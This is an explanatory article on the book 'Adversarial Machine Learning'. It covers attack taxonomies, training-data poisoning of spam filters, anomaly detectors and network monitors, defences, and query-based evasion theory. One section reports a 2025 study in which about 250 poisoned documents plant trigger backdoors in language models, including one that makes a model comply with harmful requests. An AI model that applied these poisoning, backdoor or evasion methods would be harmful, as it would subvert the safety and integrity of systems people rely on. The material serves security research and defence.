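# "Adversarial Machine Learning" by Joseph, Nelson, Rubinstein and Tygar

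## What is the book, and how does it classify attacks on machine learning?

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Joseph, Nelson, Rubinstein and Tygar, is a book on the security of machine learning, in which programs infer rules from example data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. It deals with people who want such programs to fail, such as spammers trying to get their mail delivered or intruders trying to evade a network monitor. Cambridge University Press published the 338-page book in 2019. It classifies the possible attacks, tries out several of them, tests defences and proves some limits on what attackers and defenders can achieve.

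Anthony Joseph and J. D. Tygar are professors at the University of California, Berkeley, where Blaine Nelson and Benjamin Rubinstein wrote their doctoral theses. When the book appeared, Nelson was a software engineer on Google's Counter-Abuse Technology team and Rubinstein was at the University of Melbourne. Much of the text reworks papers the group published between 2006 and 2012, together with three Berkeley theses. Marco Barreno's *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2008) set out the classification of attacks that organises the book. Nelson's *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010) contains early versions of the introduction, the classification chapter and three later chapters. Rubinstein's *Secure Learning and Learning for Security* covers both attacks on learning systems and the use of learning as a defence. Barreno is not a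 co-author of the book, but the four thank him in the acknowledgments and name his thesis as a source for their third chapter, *A Framework for Secure Learning* (2019).

The publisher dates the print edition to 21 February 2019 and the online edition to 14 March 2019, and the copyright date is also 2019. Some catalogues give 2017, probably because the book's Library of Congress control number begins with that year. The text is older than either date. The introduction refers to "the time of this writing in 2016", and its chronology of the field stops in that year, so it is safest to read the book as an account of the subject in about 2016.

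US government bodies funded the research, including the National Science Foundation, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, the Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency and the State Department. Some of the authors also had support from the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, the Australian Research Council, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the Open Technology Fund and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from advanced technology. Kumar reported in *AI Researcher Benjamin Rubinstein* (2016) that the institute, which was interested in AI safety, recommended $98,532 for Rubinstein to build software that probes learning systems for weak points. Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project funded the grants programme.

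The book has four parts and appendixes that are mostly proofs. Part I introduces the subject and the classification of attacks. Part II covers attacks on training data, with chapters on a simple anomaly detector, the spam filter SpamBayes and a monitor for unusual traffic on a backbone network. Part III covers attackers who don't tamper with the training data. One of its chapters is about how to release a classifier without exposing the records it was trained on, and the other is about how many test inputs an attacker needs to evade a classifier. Part IV is a single chapter of open problems.

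### Training, errors and the assumption of honest data

A classifier sorts inputs into classes. In the security problems the group studies, the input might be an email, a program or a stretch of network traffic, and there are usually two classes, harmful and harmless. To build a classifier, a designer collects examples whose true class someone has checked and runs a learning algorithm (the learner) on them. During training, the learner searches for a rule that fits these examples. The classifier then applies that rule to new inputs.

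By convention, "positive" means harmful. A false positive is a harmless input that the classifier labels harmful, such as a friend's email in the spam folder. A false negative is a harmful input that the classifier lets through. Designers can usually trade one kind of error for the other by making the classifier stricter or more lenient, and the right balance depends on the application. SpamBayes has a third label, "unsure", but the group mostly analyzes two classes because errors are harder to define with more.

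Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write a common form of training as an optimisation:

$$f^* = \arg\min_{f \in \Omega} \sum_{(x,y) \in X} \ell(y, f(x)) + \lambda \rho(f)$$

Here $X$ is the training set, $x$ is an example and $y$ is its true label. The learner searches a family $\Omega$ of candidate classifiers for the $f$ that minimises the sum of two terms. The first is the total penalty $\ell$ for wrong answers on the training set. The second is a penalty $\rho$ for complexity, scaled by $\lambda$, which discourages classifiers that merely memorise the examples.

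This formula does not include future inputs. A low score on the training set suggests good later performance only if later inputs come from the same source as the training examples and have the same statistical make-up. Statisticians call this the stationarity assumption. Ordinary data often depart from it slightly, but an attacker can break it on purpose, either by tampering with the training examples or by choosing later inputs that look unlike any of them. Barreno and colleagues call learning under a broken stationarity assumption "the crux of the secure learning problem". Learning is attractive for security work because it can adapt to new data, but this also gives an attacker a way to interfere with it.

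Nelson uses an imaginary spam filter to show how many ways there are to attack a learning system. The filter measures a few properties of each email, such as the length of the subject line, keeps the ten that appear most often in spam, and fits a simple statistical model to them. A spammer who learns which properties the filter uses can write spam that matches normal mail on all of them. Knowing the model helps too, because such a simple model can't separate some mixtures of spam and normal mail. The spammer can also send messages with misleading features and wait for the filter to train on them. Even without these methods, the spammer can send test messages until one gets through.

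### The three axes

The classification sorts attacks by what the attacker can influence, what kind of harm results, and how specific the attacker's aim is. The table gives the 2011 version, which includes privacy.

| Axis | Class | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Causative | The attacker alters the training data |
| | Exploratory | The attacker leaves training alone and exploits or probes the trained classifier |
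| Security violation | Integrity | Harmful inputs get through as false negatives |
| | Availability | Errors, above all false positives, make the system unusable |
| | Privacy | The attacker extracts confidential information about the training data or the users |
| Specificity | Targeted | The attacker cares about one input or a few |
| | Indiscriminate | Any input from a broad class will do |

The axes are independent, so any choice on one can go with any choice on the others. Specificity is a continuous scale, and its two labels mark the ends. In this scheme, "attack" always means an attack on the learner, and "intrusion" means an attack on the computers that the learner protects.

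Barreno and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a filter that judges email by its words. In their causative integrity attack, a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the innocent message "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two contain the same words in a different order. If the filter ignores word order and has trained on the innocent message as legitimate mail, it is more likely to pass the pitch. The attack depends on the filter retraining before the campaign starts, and it works less well for words like "Viagra" that already count heavily as signs of spam.

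In a causative availability attack, the attacker instead causes the filter to block the victim's legitimate mail. The attacker sends spam containing many ordinary words, and the filter learns to associate those words with spam. A targeted attacker might want to block one message, such as a competitor's bid, while an indiscriminate one tries to make the whole filter useless.

In the familiar exploratory integrity attack, a spammer disguises a message until the filter accepts it, perhaps by swapping suspicious words for rarer synonyms. The disguise also garbles the advertisement, which then sells less.

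The example of an exploratory availability attack is a spammer who forges the victim's address as the sender of a huge campaign. Bounce notices, holiday replies and angry complaints then fill the victim's inbox. This is the least convincing of the four examples, because the attack would work about as well if the filter had never learned anything. Barreno and colleagues found few published attacks of this kind on learning components, and suspected that someone who wants to disrupt a service without touching the training data has easier options. They also mention a better example, in which the attacker sends many images to a filter whose image analysis is slow.

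A privacy attack on the same filter would use its classifications of test messages to infer something about the private mail in its training set. The attack would also be causative if the attacker planted training messages to make the filter reveal more about that private mail.

Barreno argued that causative attacks are in one sense more fundamentally attacks on learning. Many kinds of system perform poorly on cleverly altered inputs, but only a system that learns from data can end up with a wrong model because of an attacker. Causative attacks are now usually called poisoning, as in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a 2012 paper that cites the 2010 classification for the distinction between causative and exploratory attacks.

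### How the scheme changed between 2006 and 2011

The three axes first appeared in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), which used a network intrusion detector as its running example. The security violation axis had two values, integrity and availability. The paper noted that someone who knows where a classifier's boundary lies might infer confidential facts about the training data, but it did not include this privacy problem in the classification.

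The 2010 paper kept the same axes, which define eight classes of attack, and used them to sort the existing literature on attacks against spam filters, intrusion detectors and virus-signature generators. It also described attack and defence as a game, as Barreno had in his thesis two years earlier. Privacy was still missing from both the paper and Nelson's thesis of November 2010.

Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) added privacy violations as a third value on the security violation axis in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a workshop paper with the same title as the book. Its five authors include all four who wrote the book. They wrote that the original scheme had not captured privacy violations, and they discussed them in a separate section because they differ in kind from the other two values. The book keeps this arrangement, with privacy at the end of its classification chapter.

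The meaning of "availability" also changed. In 2006, an availability attack was one that caused so many false positives and false negatives that the system became useless. The 2010 paper tied the term mainly to false positives, and the 2011 paper uses both definitions within a page of each other. The difference is small for most purposes, but it matters when classifying an attack that ruins a spam filter by letting all the spam in.

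### Attack and defence as a game

The game turns the axes into something that an analyst can calculate with. In the exploratory version, as Barreno and colleagues define it, play goes as follows:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm $H$.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure $A_E$ for generating the inputs that the classifier will face.
3. A training set $X$ comes from a source outside the attacker's control, and the algorithm turns it into a classifier, $f = H(X)$.
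4. The attacker's procedure, using whatever the attacker knows about $X$ and $f$, produces a distribution of inputs, which supplies an evaluation set $E$.
5. The two sides settle up according to the total cost $\sum_{(x,y) \in E} C(x, f(x), y)$, which depends on each input, the classifier's label for it and its true label.

The causative game differs from the exploratory game at step 2, where the attacker also chooses a second procedure, $A_T$, that shapes the source of the training data. The attacker therefore influences the classifier, which only the defender controls in the exploratory game, as well as the inputs it classifies.

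In either case, the defender moves first and has to pick an algorithm before seeing any contaminated data, so the attacker has the advantage of responding to that choice. The attacker chooses a procedure instead of a fixed list of inputs, so the attack can depend on the trained classifier. For example, $A_E$ may include queries, in which the attacker submits a single input to see which label the classifier returns. The book also considers a repeated game in which both players remember earlier rounds, which is closer to the situation of a spam filter that retrains every week.

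Influence therefore determines the moves, and the other two axes determine the costs. In an integrity attack, false negatives have a high cost for the defender, while in an availability attack, false positives do. A targeted attack concentrates the cost on a few inputs, and an indiscriminate attack spreads it across many. For simplicity, *Adversarial Machine Learning* assumes that whatever hurts the defender helps the attacker to a similar degree, though the framework does not depend on this assumption.

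The game has no term for privacy loss. Its cost formula counts only whether labels are right or wrong, and a classifier can leak its training data while labelling every input correctly. That is a good reason to treat privacy separately, as the 2011 paper and the book do.

The outcome of the causative game also depends heavily on how much of the training data the attacker controls. Barreno and colleagues cite a theorem that Michael Kearns and Ming Li published in 1993. It shows that if a learner must, with high probability, reach an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$, an attacker with free control over a fraction $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the training examples can in general prevent it from doing so. For a target of 5% errors, that is about 4.8% of the data. The theorem assumes a particular mathematical model of learning that does not cover every real system, so it is more useful as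 a warning than for predicting how a given system will perform under attack.

### Four principles from computer security

The book's introduction presents four working principles borrowed from older branches of computer security. The same four appear in Nelson's thesis. One of them, proactive analysis, means looking for attacks before a system goes into use, when it is easy to repair and nobody has yet lost confidence in it.

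Kerckhoffs' Principle (1883) holds that security should not rest on unrealistic hopes of secrecy. Cryptographers follow it by publishing their algorithms and hiding only a key. For machine learning, Joseph and colleagues take it to mean that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and can find out something about the training data. It is harder to decide what else to assume the attacker knows. A random element inside the learner might serve as a kind of key, but Huang and colleagues knew of no strong guarantee it would provide. They thought it more reasonable to assume that the data is partly secret, though they noted that a spammer can always add to a victim's data by sending mail. The group's first paper, by Barreno and colleagues in 2006, relied on secrecy more than the principle would suggest. They listed "information hiding" as a defence against every kind of exploratory attack, although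 they also doubted how much a designer gains by hiding the training set.

Conservative design means avoiding needless assumptions about what the attacker cannot do. A designer who plans for the worst case is less likely to be surprised. But Joseph et al. warn that analyzing an all-powerful attacker is of little use for predicting how a system will fare against real ones, who work under constraints, and can make the prospects for learning look bleaker than they are. An attacker who knows the algorithm, the features and all the data can reconstruct the classifier exactly and design the best possible attack on it, whether the system is good or bad.

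Their answer is the fourth principle, threat modelling. The analyst writes down what each likely attacker wants, knows and can do, and then measures how much damage the attacker can do with a given amount of effort. Huang and colleagues distinguish two common limits on effort. Under an insertion model, the attacker adds a small number of examples and fully controls their content, like a spammer writing mail. Under an alteration model, the attacker can change any or all of the examples, but only by a limited amount, like someone adding traffic to a network that other people are also using. The analysis includes the worst case as one setting among several. In the group's network study, the strongest attacker knows all future traffic on every link, which is impossible in practice. The group included that attacker to find the limits of this kind of poisoning, and compared the results with those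 of attackers who can see a single link or nothing at all.

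## How can an attacker corrupt what a system learns?

Part II of the book measures how much damage an attacker can do by tampering with training data. All three systems it covers retrain on new data, some of which the attacker can supply.

### Dragging the mean of an anomaly detector

An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and flags whatever differs. A simple one computes the mean of past data and flags any point further than a fixed radius $R$ from it. The accepted region is a ball, or a hypersphere when there are many dimensions. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) studies this kind of detector because it is easy to train and analyse. The work grew out of an email virus detector that Nelson had helped build without considering that someone might contaminate its training data.

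The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious point, the target, outside the ball. The detector retrains only on points it has accepted, so the attacker submits points on the edge of the ball, on the side facing the target. The detector accepts each one, which pulls the mean slightly towards the target. The ball moves with the mean until it covers the target. Nelson gave this attacker every advantage, including full knowledge of the detector and control of all new data once the attack begins.

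Suppose the detector keeps all its data. When it holds $n$ points and an attack point arrives, it has $n+1$ points and the mean moves by $R/(n+1)$. Each step is smaller than the last. Starting from $N$ ordinary points, $M$ attack points move the mean by

$$R\left(\frac{1}{N+1} + \frac{1}{N+2} + \dots + \frac{1}{N+M}\right) \approx R \ln\frac{N+M}{N}.$$

Moving it $k$ radii therefore takes about $N(e^k - 1)$ attack points. For $N = 100$ and $k = 3$ that is roughly 1,900 points, and for $k = 6$ it is about 40,000.

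Nelson's thesis gives the same result as a lower bound, $M \geq N(\exp(D/R) - 1)$. The text describes $D$ as a number of radii, but the formula only makes sense if $D$ is the distance moved. For a detector that retrains in batches, only $T$ times during the attack, the thesis gives a lower bound of $N(1 - D/(RT))^{-T} - N$ points. In the three-radius example, five retrainings would raise the number from 1,900 to about 9,700, because the attacker has to wait for the ball to move before placing points further out.

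This helps the defender, but Nelson pointed out that a detector that never discards data also adapts slowly to legitimate changes. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a detector that holds a fixed number of points and drops one whenever a new one arrives. If each new point replaces an average one, every attack point moves the mean by a constant $R/n$. Moving the mean three radii then takes about 300 points when $n = 100$, and the number of attack points needed grows only in proportion to the distance.

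Kloft and Laskov restored some protection by limiting the fraction $\nu$ of new data that the attacker controls. A short calculation shows why this helps. Once the mean is a distance $d$ from its starting place, each attack point still pushes it forward by $R/n$, but an honest point pulls it back by $d/n$ on average. The two effects balance when

$$d = R\,\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

An attacker with 10% of the traffic can expect to move the mean only about a ninth of a radius, however long the attack lasts. Moving it three radii would take 75% of the traffic. Both figures assume that the detector accepts all honest points. Kloft and Laskov later drop this assumption when they add a limit on false alarms. Their experiments with real web traffic and exploits confirmed that their bounds were tight.

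### Turning ordinary words into signs of spam

SpamBayes is an open-source spam filter that judges an email by the words and other character strings (tokens) it contains. Nelson chose it because it relies purely on learning and was popular, with over 700,000 downloads. BogoFilter, Mozilla's Thunderbird and the learning component of SpamAssassin use the same underlying algorithm.

Training consists of counting. If a word appears in $s$ of $S$ spam messages and $h$ of $H$ good ones, its raw spam score is

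$$P = \frac{s/S}{s/S + h/H}.$$

SpamBayes moves the scores of rare tokens towards 0.5, so that a single appearance does not count as strong evidence. To judge a new message, it takes up to 150 tokens with the most extreme scores, excluding any between 0.4 and 0.6, and combines them with a statistical test that treats them as independent. By default, it labels a message good if the combined score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise.

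Without the adjustment for rare words, a word that appears in 100 of 5,000 good messages and 5 of 5,000 spam messages scores about 0.05, which is strong evidence of good mail. If an attacker sends 101 messages containing the word and the filter trains on them as spam, the score rises to 0.51, and SpamBayes would then ignore the word. The same attack has a larger effect on a rarer word, raising the score of one that appears in two good messages and no spam from 0 to 0.98.

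Nelson assumed that the attacker can send mail that the filter will train on but can't alter message headers. In the main attacks, the attacker also can't get a message labelled as good. Careful labelling doesn't protect the filter, because the attack messages are spam and a user who labels them correctly helps the attacker.

The dictionary attack is the indiscriminate availability attack described earlier, with a huge list of words in every message. The user either gives up on the filter or searches the spam folder for missing mail, and sees the spammer's advertisements in both cases. The focused attack is the targeted version, and includes only words likely to appear in one email, such as the names of a competitor's products and staff. A pseudospam attack instead aims to get later spam past the filter. The attacker combines ordinary text with the headers that spam will use, and hopes the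 user labels the message as good.

The experiments used a public collection of 92,189 emails based on mail from the energy company Enron. Nelson mostly trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and averaged the results over ten splits of the data. The table shows how much good mail the filter misclassified after 101 dictionary messages, about 1% of the training set. The "optimal" attack simulates messages that contain every possible token.

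| Source of words | Words per attack message | Good mail misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | All possible tokens | 96% |
| Usenet, larger list | 90,000 | 37% |
| Usenet, smaller list | 25,000 | 19% |
| Aspell dictionary | 98,568 | 18% |

The lists from Usenet, an online discussion system, did better for their size because they include slang and common misspellings. Rubinstein gives a false positive rate of 40% for a 1% dictionary attack, close to the result for the larger Usenet list.

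These attacks are larger than 1% when measured in tokens rather than messages. Nelson notes that 204 messages of the Aspell attack contain seven times as many tokens as the original training set. At that rate, the 101 messages in the table supplied more than three quarters of all the training tokens after the attack. A limit on message size would block the crudest version, but an attacker could split the dictionary across more messages.

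The focused attack needs much less text. Nelson tested it on 20 target emails in each split. Unlike in the group's 2008 experiments, the attacker knew a fixed percentage of each target's tokens. When the attacker knew half the tokens, 101 attack messages made the filter label over 90% of the targets as spam or unsure. In the pseudospam test, training SpamBayes on a few hundred of the attacker's messages as good mail raised the share of the attacker's later spam that it misclassified from about 10% to more than 80%. That result depends on users mislabelling the messages, which Nelson considered a less compelling assumption.

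The defence, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), tests each candidate message before the filter trains on it. It trains one small filter with the message and another without it, then compares their accuracy on labelled messages. RONI repeats the comparison on three samples and rejects the message if it lowers accuracy unusually far compared with 50 ordinary messages.

RONI caught every dictionary attack message in the tests. With a training set of about 1,000 messages and 1% contamination, the optimal attack left only 4.6% of good mail correctly labelled, and RONI brought this back to 95%. Without an attack, RONI wrongly rejected about 3% of messages. The filter then labelled 95% of good mail correctly, down from 98%, but it also labelled 87% of spam correctly, up from 80%, perhaps because some of the rejected messages had confused it.

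RONI did badly against the focused attack. It removed only 7% of attack messages when the attacker knew 10% of the target's tokens, and 25% when the attacker knew all of them. In the second case, 79% of the targets were still classified as spam or unsure. The test messages usually have little in common with the one email under attack, so the damage doesn't show up in the test. RONI also needs a set of messages that the defender already trusts, takes a lot of computation and may reject a new type of spam.

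Nelson printed several real emails that looked like dictionary or focused attacks, with strings of rare words and no advertisement. Too few such emails had appeared to poison a large commercial filter.

### Hiding an attack in network traffic

In the network study, the attacker wants to overwhelm a victim with traffic (a denial-of-service attack) without setting off an alarm on the backbone network that carries it. The detector, designed by Lakhina, Crovella and Diot, uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most.

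Every five minutes, the network records the volume of traffic on each link. These volumes form a list of numbers $x$, or a point in a space with one dimension per link. PCA finds the direction along which past points varied most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to it, and so on. On Abilene, a US research backbone, four directions accounted for most of the variation. Together they form the normal subspace. Whatever part of a new measurement lies outside it is the residual, and the detector raises an alarm if

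$$\lVert (I - VV^\top)(x - c) \rVert^2 > Q,$$

where $c$ is the mean of past measurements, the columns of $V$ are the four directions and $Q$ is the threshold.

A flood between two points on the network adds traffic to every link on the route, so it pushes $x$ in a fixed direction. If that direction is at right angles to the normal subspace, the whole change appears in the residual. At 30 degrees, only half its length does. Before the flood, the attacker tries to reduce this angle by adding spurious traffic, called chaff, to the same route during training. The chaff makes traffic on the route vary more, so PCA rotates the normal subspace towards the flood's direction.

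The three attackers mentioned earlier see different amounts of traffic and add chaff in different ways. The uninformed attacker adds fixed amounts at random times. The locally informed attacker adds chaff when traffic is already heavy on the one link it can see, which increases the variation more efficiently. The globally informed attacker can add chaff anywhere, but Nelson's approximate solution to this attacker's optimisation problem still puts all of it on the target route.

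The tests used Abilene data from 2004, which covered 144 routes, including those that start and end at the same point. The group trained the detector on one week of traffic and simulated a flood on every route in each five-minute window of the next. They picked weeks in which the original detector worked especially well. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. When chaff raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28% against the locally informed attacker and 38% against the globally informed one. The increase to 28% is about 7.6-fold, though Nelson calls it eight-fold and Rubinstein seven-fold.

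A patient attacker can use less chaff at a time. In the "boiling frog" attack, the amount grows each week, and each retraining makes the detector more tolerant of the next increase. When traffic on the attacked links grew by 5% a week, the miss rate reached 50% after three weeks. Reaching that rate with a single week of poisoning took an 18% increase. These results come from simulated traffic with stable long-term patterns, because the original detector often performed poorly from week to week on the real data even without an attack. They show that the method can work under conditions that favour the detector, but not how quickly it would work on a real network.

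The group's alternative detector, Antidote, uses methods from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a minority of bad data can't easily distort. PCA looks for directions with high variance, and variance depends on squared distances, so a few extreme values have a large effect. Antidote instead measures spread by the median absolute deviation, which is the data's median distance from its own median. For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, it is 1. Changing the 5 to 500 leaves it at 1 but raises the standard deviation from about 1.6 to 222. Antidote also replaces the mean with a type of median and sets its alarm threshold by a method less sensitive to outliers.

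At any level of chaff, attackers evaded Antidote about half as often as they evaded the original detector. Under slow boiling frog attacks, in which the chaff grew by 1% or 2% a week, Antidote's miss rate stayed below 20% after ten weeks. Faster attacks worked for a few weeks and then became less effective as Antidote rejected more of the chaff. Antidote performed slightly worse than the original on clean data, but it was already better with 5% chaff.

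The comparison favours Antidote in one respect, because the group optimised its strongest chaff against PCA. That chaff was the weakest of the three kinds against Antidote. An attacker who knew about Antidote would design different chaff, and Nelson lists the worst-case attack on Antidote as an open question.

For some learners, an attacker can compute a damaging training example. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* does this for a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible. The attack copies a training example, flips its label, and repeatedly moves it in the direction that most increases the classifier's errors on a separate set of data. This finds a good attack, though not necessarily the best one.

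### Shares of the data and numbers of documents

The spam and network studies describe the attacker's effort mainly as a share, such as 1% of the messages or 10% more traffic. If poisoning always required a fixed share, it would become harder as training sets grew. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does for large language models, which learn to generate text from huge collections of documents. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

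The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger phrase followed by random text into the training data. This was meant to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger but behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter model, which is about 6,000 times less than 1%.

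Smaller experiments gave similar results for other backdoors. One made an existing model switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoned examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, but success depended mainly on how many of them the model had trained on. Another experiment used fine-tuning, the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, to make models comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present.

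Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean data. The way SpamBayes scores words suggests another reason. To make a common word look like spam, the attacker has to outweigh all the good messages that contain it, so the number of attack messages needed grows with the training set. But if a word appears in no other mail, its score depends only on the number of attack messages. Ten of them raise it to about 0.95, whether the filter has trained on a thousand messages or a million. A backdoor trigger is like the rare word, since clean documents hardly ever contain it and so provide little evidence against what the attacker teaches the model.

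The fine-tuning experiments fit this explanation. Souly and colleagues always paired the poisoned examples with an equal number of harmful requests that the model should refuse. Only the number of harmless examples varied independently, and it had little effect on the backdoor. The poisoned share of the training data is therefore still a sensible measure for an attack that has to change how a system treats ordinary inputs, as the dictionary attack does. It can be misleading for a backdoor, which can succeed even when that share is small.

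The results cover models of up to 13 billion parameters, and the main experiment used a backdoor that is easy to measure but not especially dangerous. The language-switching backdoor gradually weakened when training continued on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. How quickly it weakened depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data, but they had too few runs to explain why.

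## How many queries does evasion take, and what does privacy cost in accuracy?

The two chapters of Part III, on evasion and privacy, deal with attacks on a trained classifier. The introduction presents the privacy of training data as a special case of a wider problem of how much an attacker can learn by probing a classifier. Both chapters consist mainly of theorems, and the privacy chapter also shows how much accuracy a defender gives up to protect the training data.

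### The cheapest disguise

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, first posed the evasion problem in this form. A spammer has an ideal message, $x^A$, which the filter blocks, and wants to find the smallest change that gets it through. The spammer doesn't know the filter's rules but can open an account behind it, send test messages and see which ones arrive. Each test message is a query that returns only a label.

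A cost function measures how much a change hurts the attacker:

$$A(x) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} c_d\,|x_d - x^A_d|$$

The attacker's cost is a weighted $\ell_1$ cost, where $D$ is the number of features and $c_d$ is the cost of changing feature $d$ by one unit. For example, removing the product's name from an advertisement costs more than removing an ordinary word. The minimal adversarial cost (MAC) is the lowest cost at which any input gets past the classifier. The attacker tries to find an undetected input that costs at most $(1+\varepsilon)$ times the MAC, using few queries.

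Lowd and Meek solved the problem for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. For numeric features, their method estimates each weight by searching along one feature at a time, then changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present, are harder. Even deciding whether a feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient general method. But if all changes cost the same, a simple procedure of undoing and swapping changes evades the classifier with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

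Lowd and Meek tested this procedure on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Against the naive Bayes filter, an attacker with a list of 23,000 words needed a median of 261,000 queries and changed 23 words. With only the 1,000 most common words, the attacker needed 25,000 queries and changed 34 words. With either list, the median run changed at most 14% more words than the minimum needed. These figures leave out the 16% of runs in which the attacker never found a word that changed the label. Even 25,000 test messages would be a lot to send to one account, but Lowd and Meek had designed the procedure to be easy to analyse and expected that knowledge of spam could greatly reduce the number.

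### Searching along one feature at a time

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to a much larger family of classifiers. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and a classifier is convex-inducing if at least one of its two classes forms a convex region. Linear classifiers, the hypersphere detector and some detectors based on PCA are all convex-inducing.

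Suppose first that the detected class is convex. The inputs with cost at most $B$ form a "ball" around $x^A$. With $\ell_1$ cost, this ball is a diamond in two dimensions and an octahedron in three. In $D$ dimensions it has $2D$ corners, and the attacker reaches each one by raising or lowering a single feature as far as $B$ allows. Every other point in the ball is a weighted average of the corners.

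The attacker queries the corners. If the classifier detects all of them, it must also detect everything between them, because the detected class is convex, so the MAC is at least $B$. If one corner gets through, the attacker has a disguise that costs $B$. Either way, the attacker learns on which side of $B$ the MAC lies, and can home in on it by binary search. The search starts with a lower and an upper bound on the MAC and tries the geometric mean of the two, so each step replaces the ratio between the bounds with its square root. If the ratio is $G$ at the start, the number of steps is

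$$L = \left\lceil \log_2 \frac{\log_2 G}{\log_2 (1+\varepsilon)} \right\rceil.$$

With $D = 100$, $G = 1{,}024$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the ratio falls from 1,024 to 32, then to 5.7, and drops below 1.1 at the seventh step. Each step checks at most 200 corners, so the search needs at most 1,400 queries. It often needs fewer, because the attacker can end a step as soon as one corner evades detection. The attacker can then drop every direction in which the classifier detected a change at that cost, since convexity guarantees that it also detects lower-cost changes in that direction.

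The plain search does worst when the detected region extends equally far in every direction, because no direction drops out. Nelson and colleagues therefore designed a version that first takes about $\sqrt{L}$ steps along one direction and only then checks the others. In the example, that means three steps followed by 199 checks. On an evenly shaped region, three such rounds are enough, for a total of 606 queries. An awkwardly shaped region can make the checks fail, however, and the guarantee for the worst case is

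$$L + (2\lceil\sqrt{L}\rceil + 1)\cdot 2D,$$

which comes to 1,407 queries and saves nothing. The guarantee only improves on the plain search when the attacker wants more precision. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the plain search takes 13 steps and up to 2,600 queries, while the improved one needs at most 1,813. No method can guarantee success with fewer than $D$ queries, or 100 in this example, so neither search is far from the best possible.

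### Where the search becomes expensive

For an anomaly detector, the convex class is usually the undetected one. Checking the corners of the cost ball no longer works, because the ball can touch the undetected region in the middle of a face while the classifier detects every corner.

Nelson and colleagues instead adapted a randomised method by Dimitris Bertsimas and Santosh Vempala. The attacker fixes a budget and takes a random walk through the undetected region, using queries to stay inside it. If no sampled point is within the budget, the attacker cuts the region through the centre of the sample and discards the side that can't contain such a point. With high probability, each cut removes at least a third of the volume. After enough cuts, the attacker has either found a point within the budget or can be almost certain that none exists.

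The number of queries grows as $D^5$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $D$ is the number of features. Theorists count this as efficient because it is polynomial, although $D^5$ is ten billion for 100 features. The result shows that evading these detectors does not require exponentially many queries, but it does not provide a practical attack.

The cost function matters as well. The general $\ell_p$ cost is

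$$A_p(x) = \left(\sum_{d=1}^{D} c_d\,|x_d - x^A_d|^p\right)^{1/p},$$

and with equal weights $p = 2$ gives ordinary straight-line distance. When $p$ is greater than 1, the ball bulges out between its corners, so detecting the corners doesn't imply detecting the whole ball. The attacker has to test many more directions. For $p = 2$ and a convex detected class, Nelson and colleagues proved that every method needs, in the worst case, at least

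$$\left(\frac{(1+\varepsilon)^2}{(1+\varepsilon)^2-1}\right)^{(D-2)/2}$$

queries. With 100 features and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about $10^{37}$.

| Cost | Detected class convex | Undetected class convex |
|---|---|---|
| $p < 1$ | Corner search works | Hard in general |
| $p = 1$ | Corner search works, with about $\sqrt{L}\,D$ queries | Random search, about $D^5$ queries |
| $p > 1$ | Exponentially many queries for a close approximation | Random search, about $D^5$ queries |

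An attacker who doesn't know which class is convex can run both searches.

The exponential bound gives defenders less protection than its size suggests. Under $\ell_2$ cost, the corner search finds a disguise within a factor of about $\sqrt{D}$ of the minimum. With 100 features, that is at most about ten times the minimum, which some attackers could accept. The bound also applies to the hardest classifiers in the family. For a linear classifier, which is also in the family, an attacker who has worked out the weights can minimise almost any cost without further queries.

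### Evasion without reconstruction

Lowd and Meek's attack on numerical features reconstructs the classifier and then calculates the best disguise. For convex classes in general, reconstructing the classifier takes exponentially many queries. The corner search avoids this because it needs only one good input. Rubinstein writes in his thesis that learning the boundary is sufficient for evasion but not necessary. After 1,400 queries, the attacker in the example knows how the classifier behaves along 200 directions and very little about the boundary between them. Many classifiers would have given the same answers, and the disguise works against all of them.

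The theory assumes that the attacker knows the features and can query any combination of their values, which may not be true in practice. A spammer has to send actual emails, and finding an email with a particular set of feature values can be difficult. The filter's answers may also be noisy or incomplete. Lowd and Meek add that an attacker who doesn't know how emails map to features may be unable to define a cost function over them. If some changes have zero cost, the search loses its guarantee, because an email that evades the filter at zero cost might be arbitrarily far from the original.

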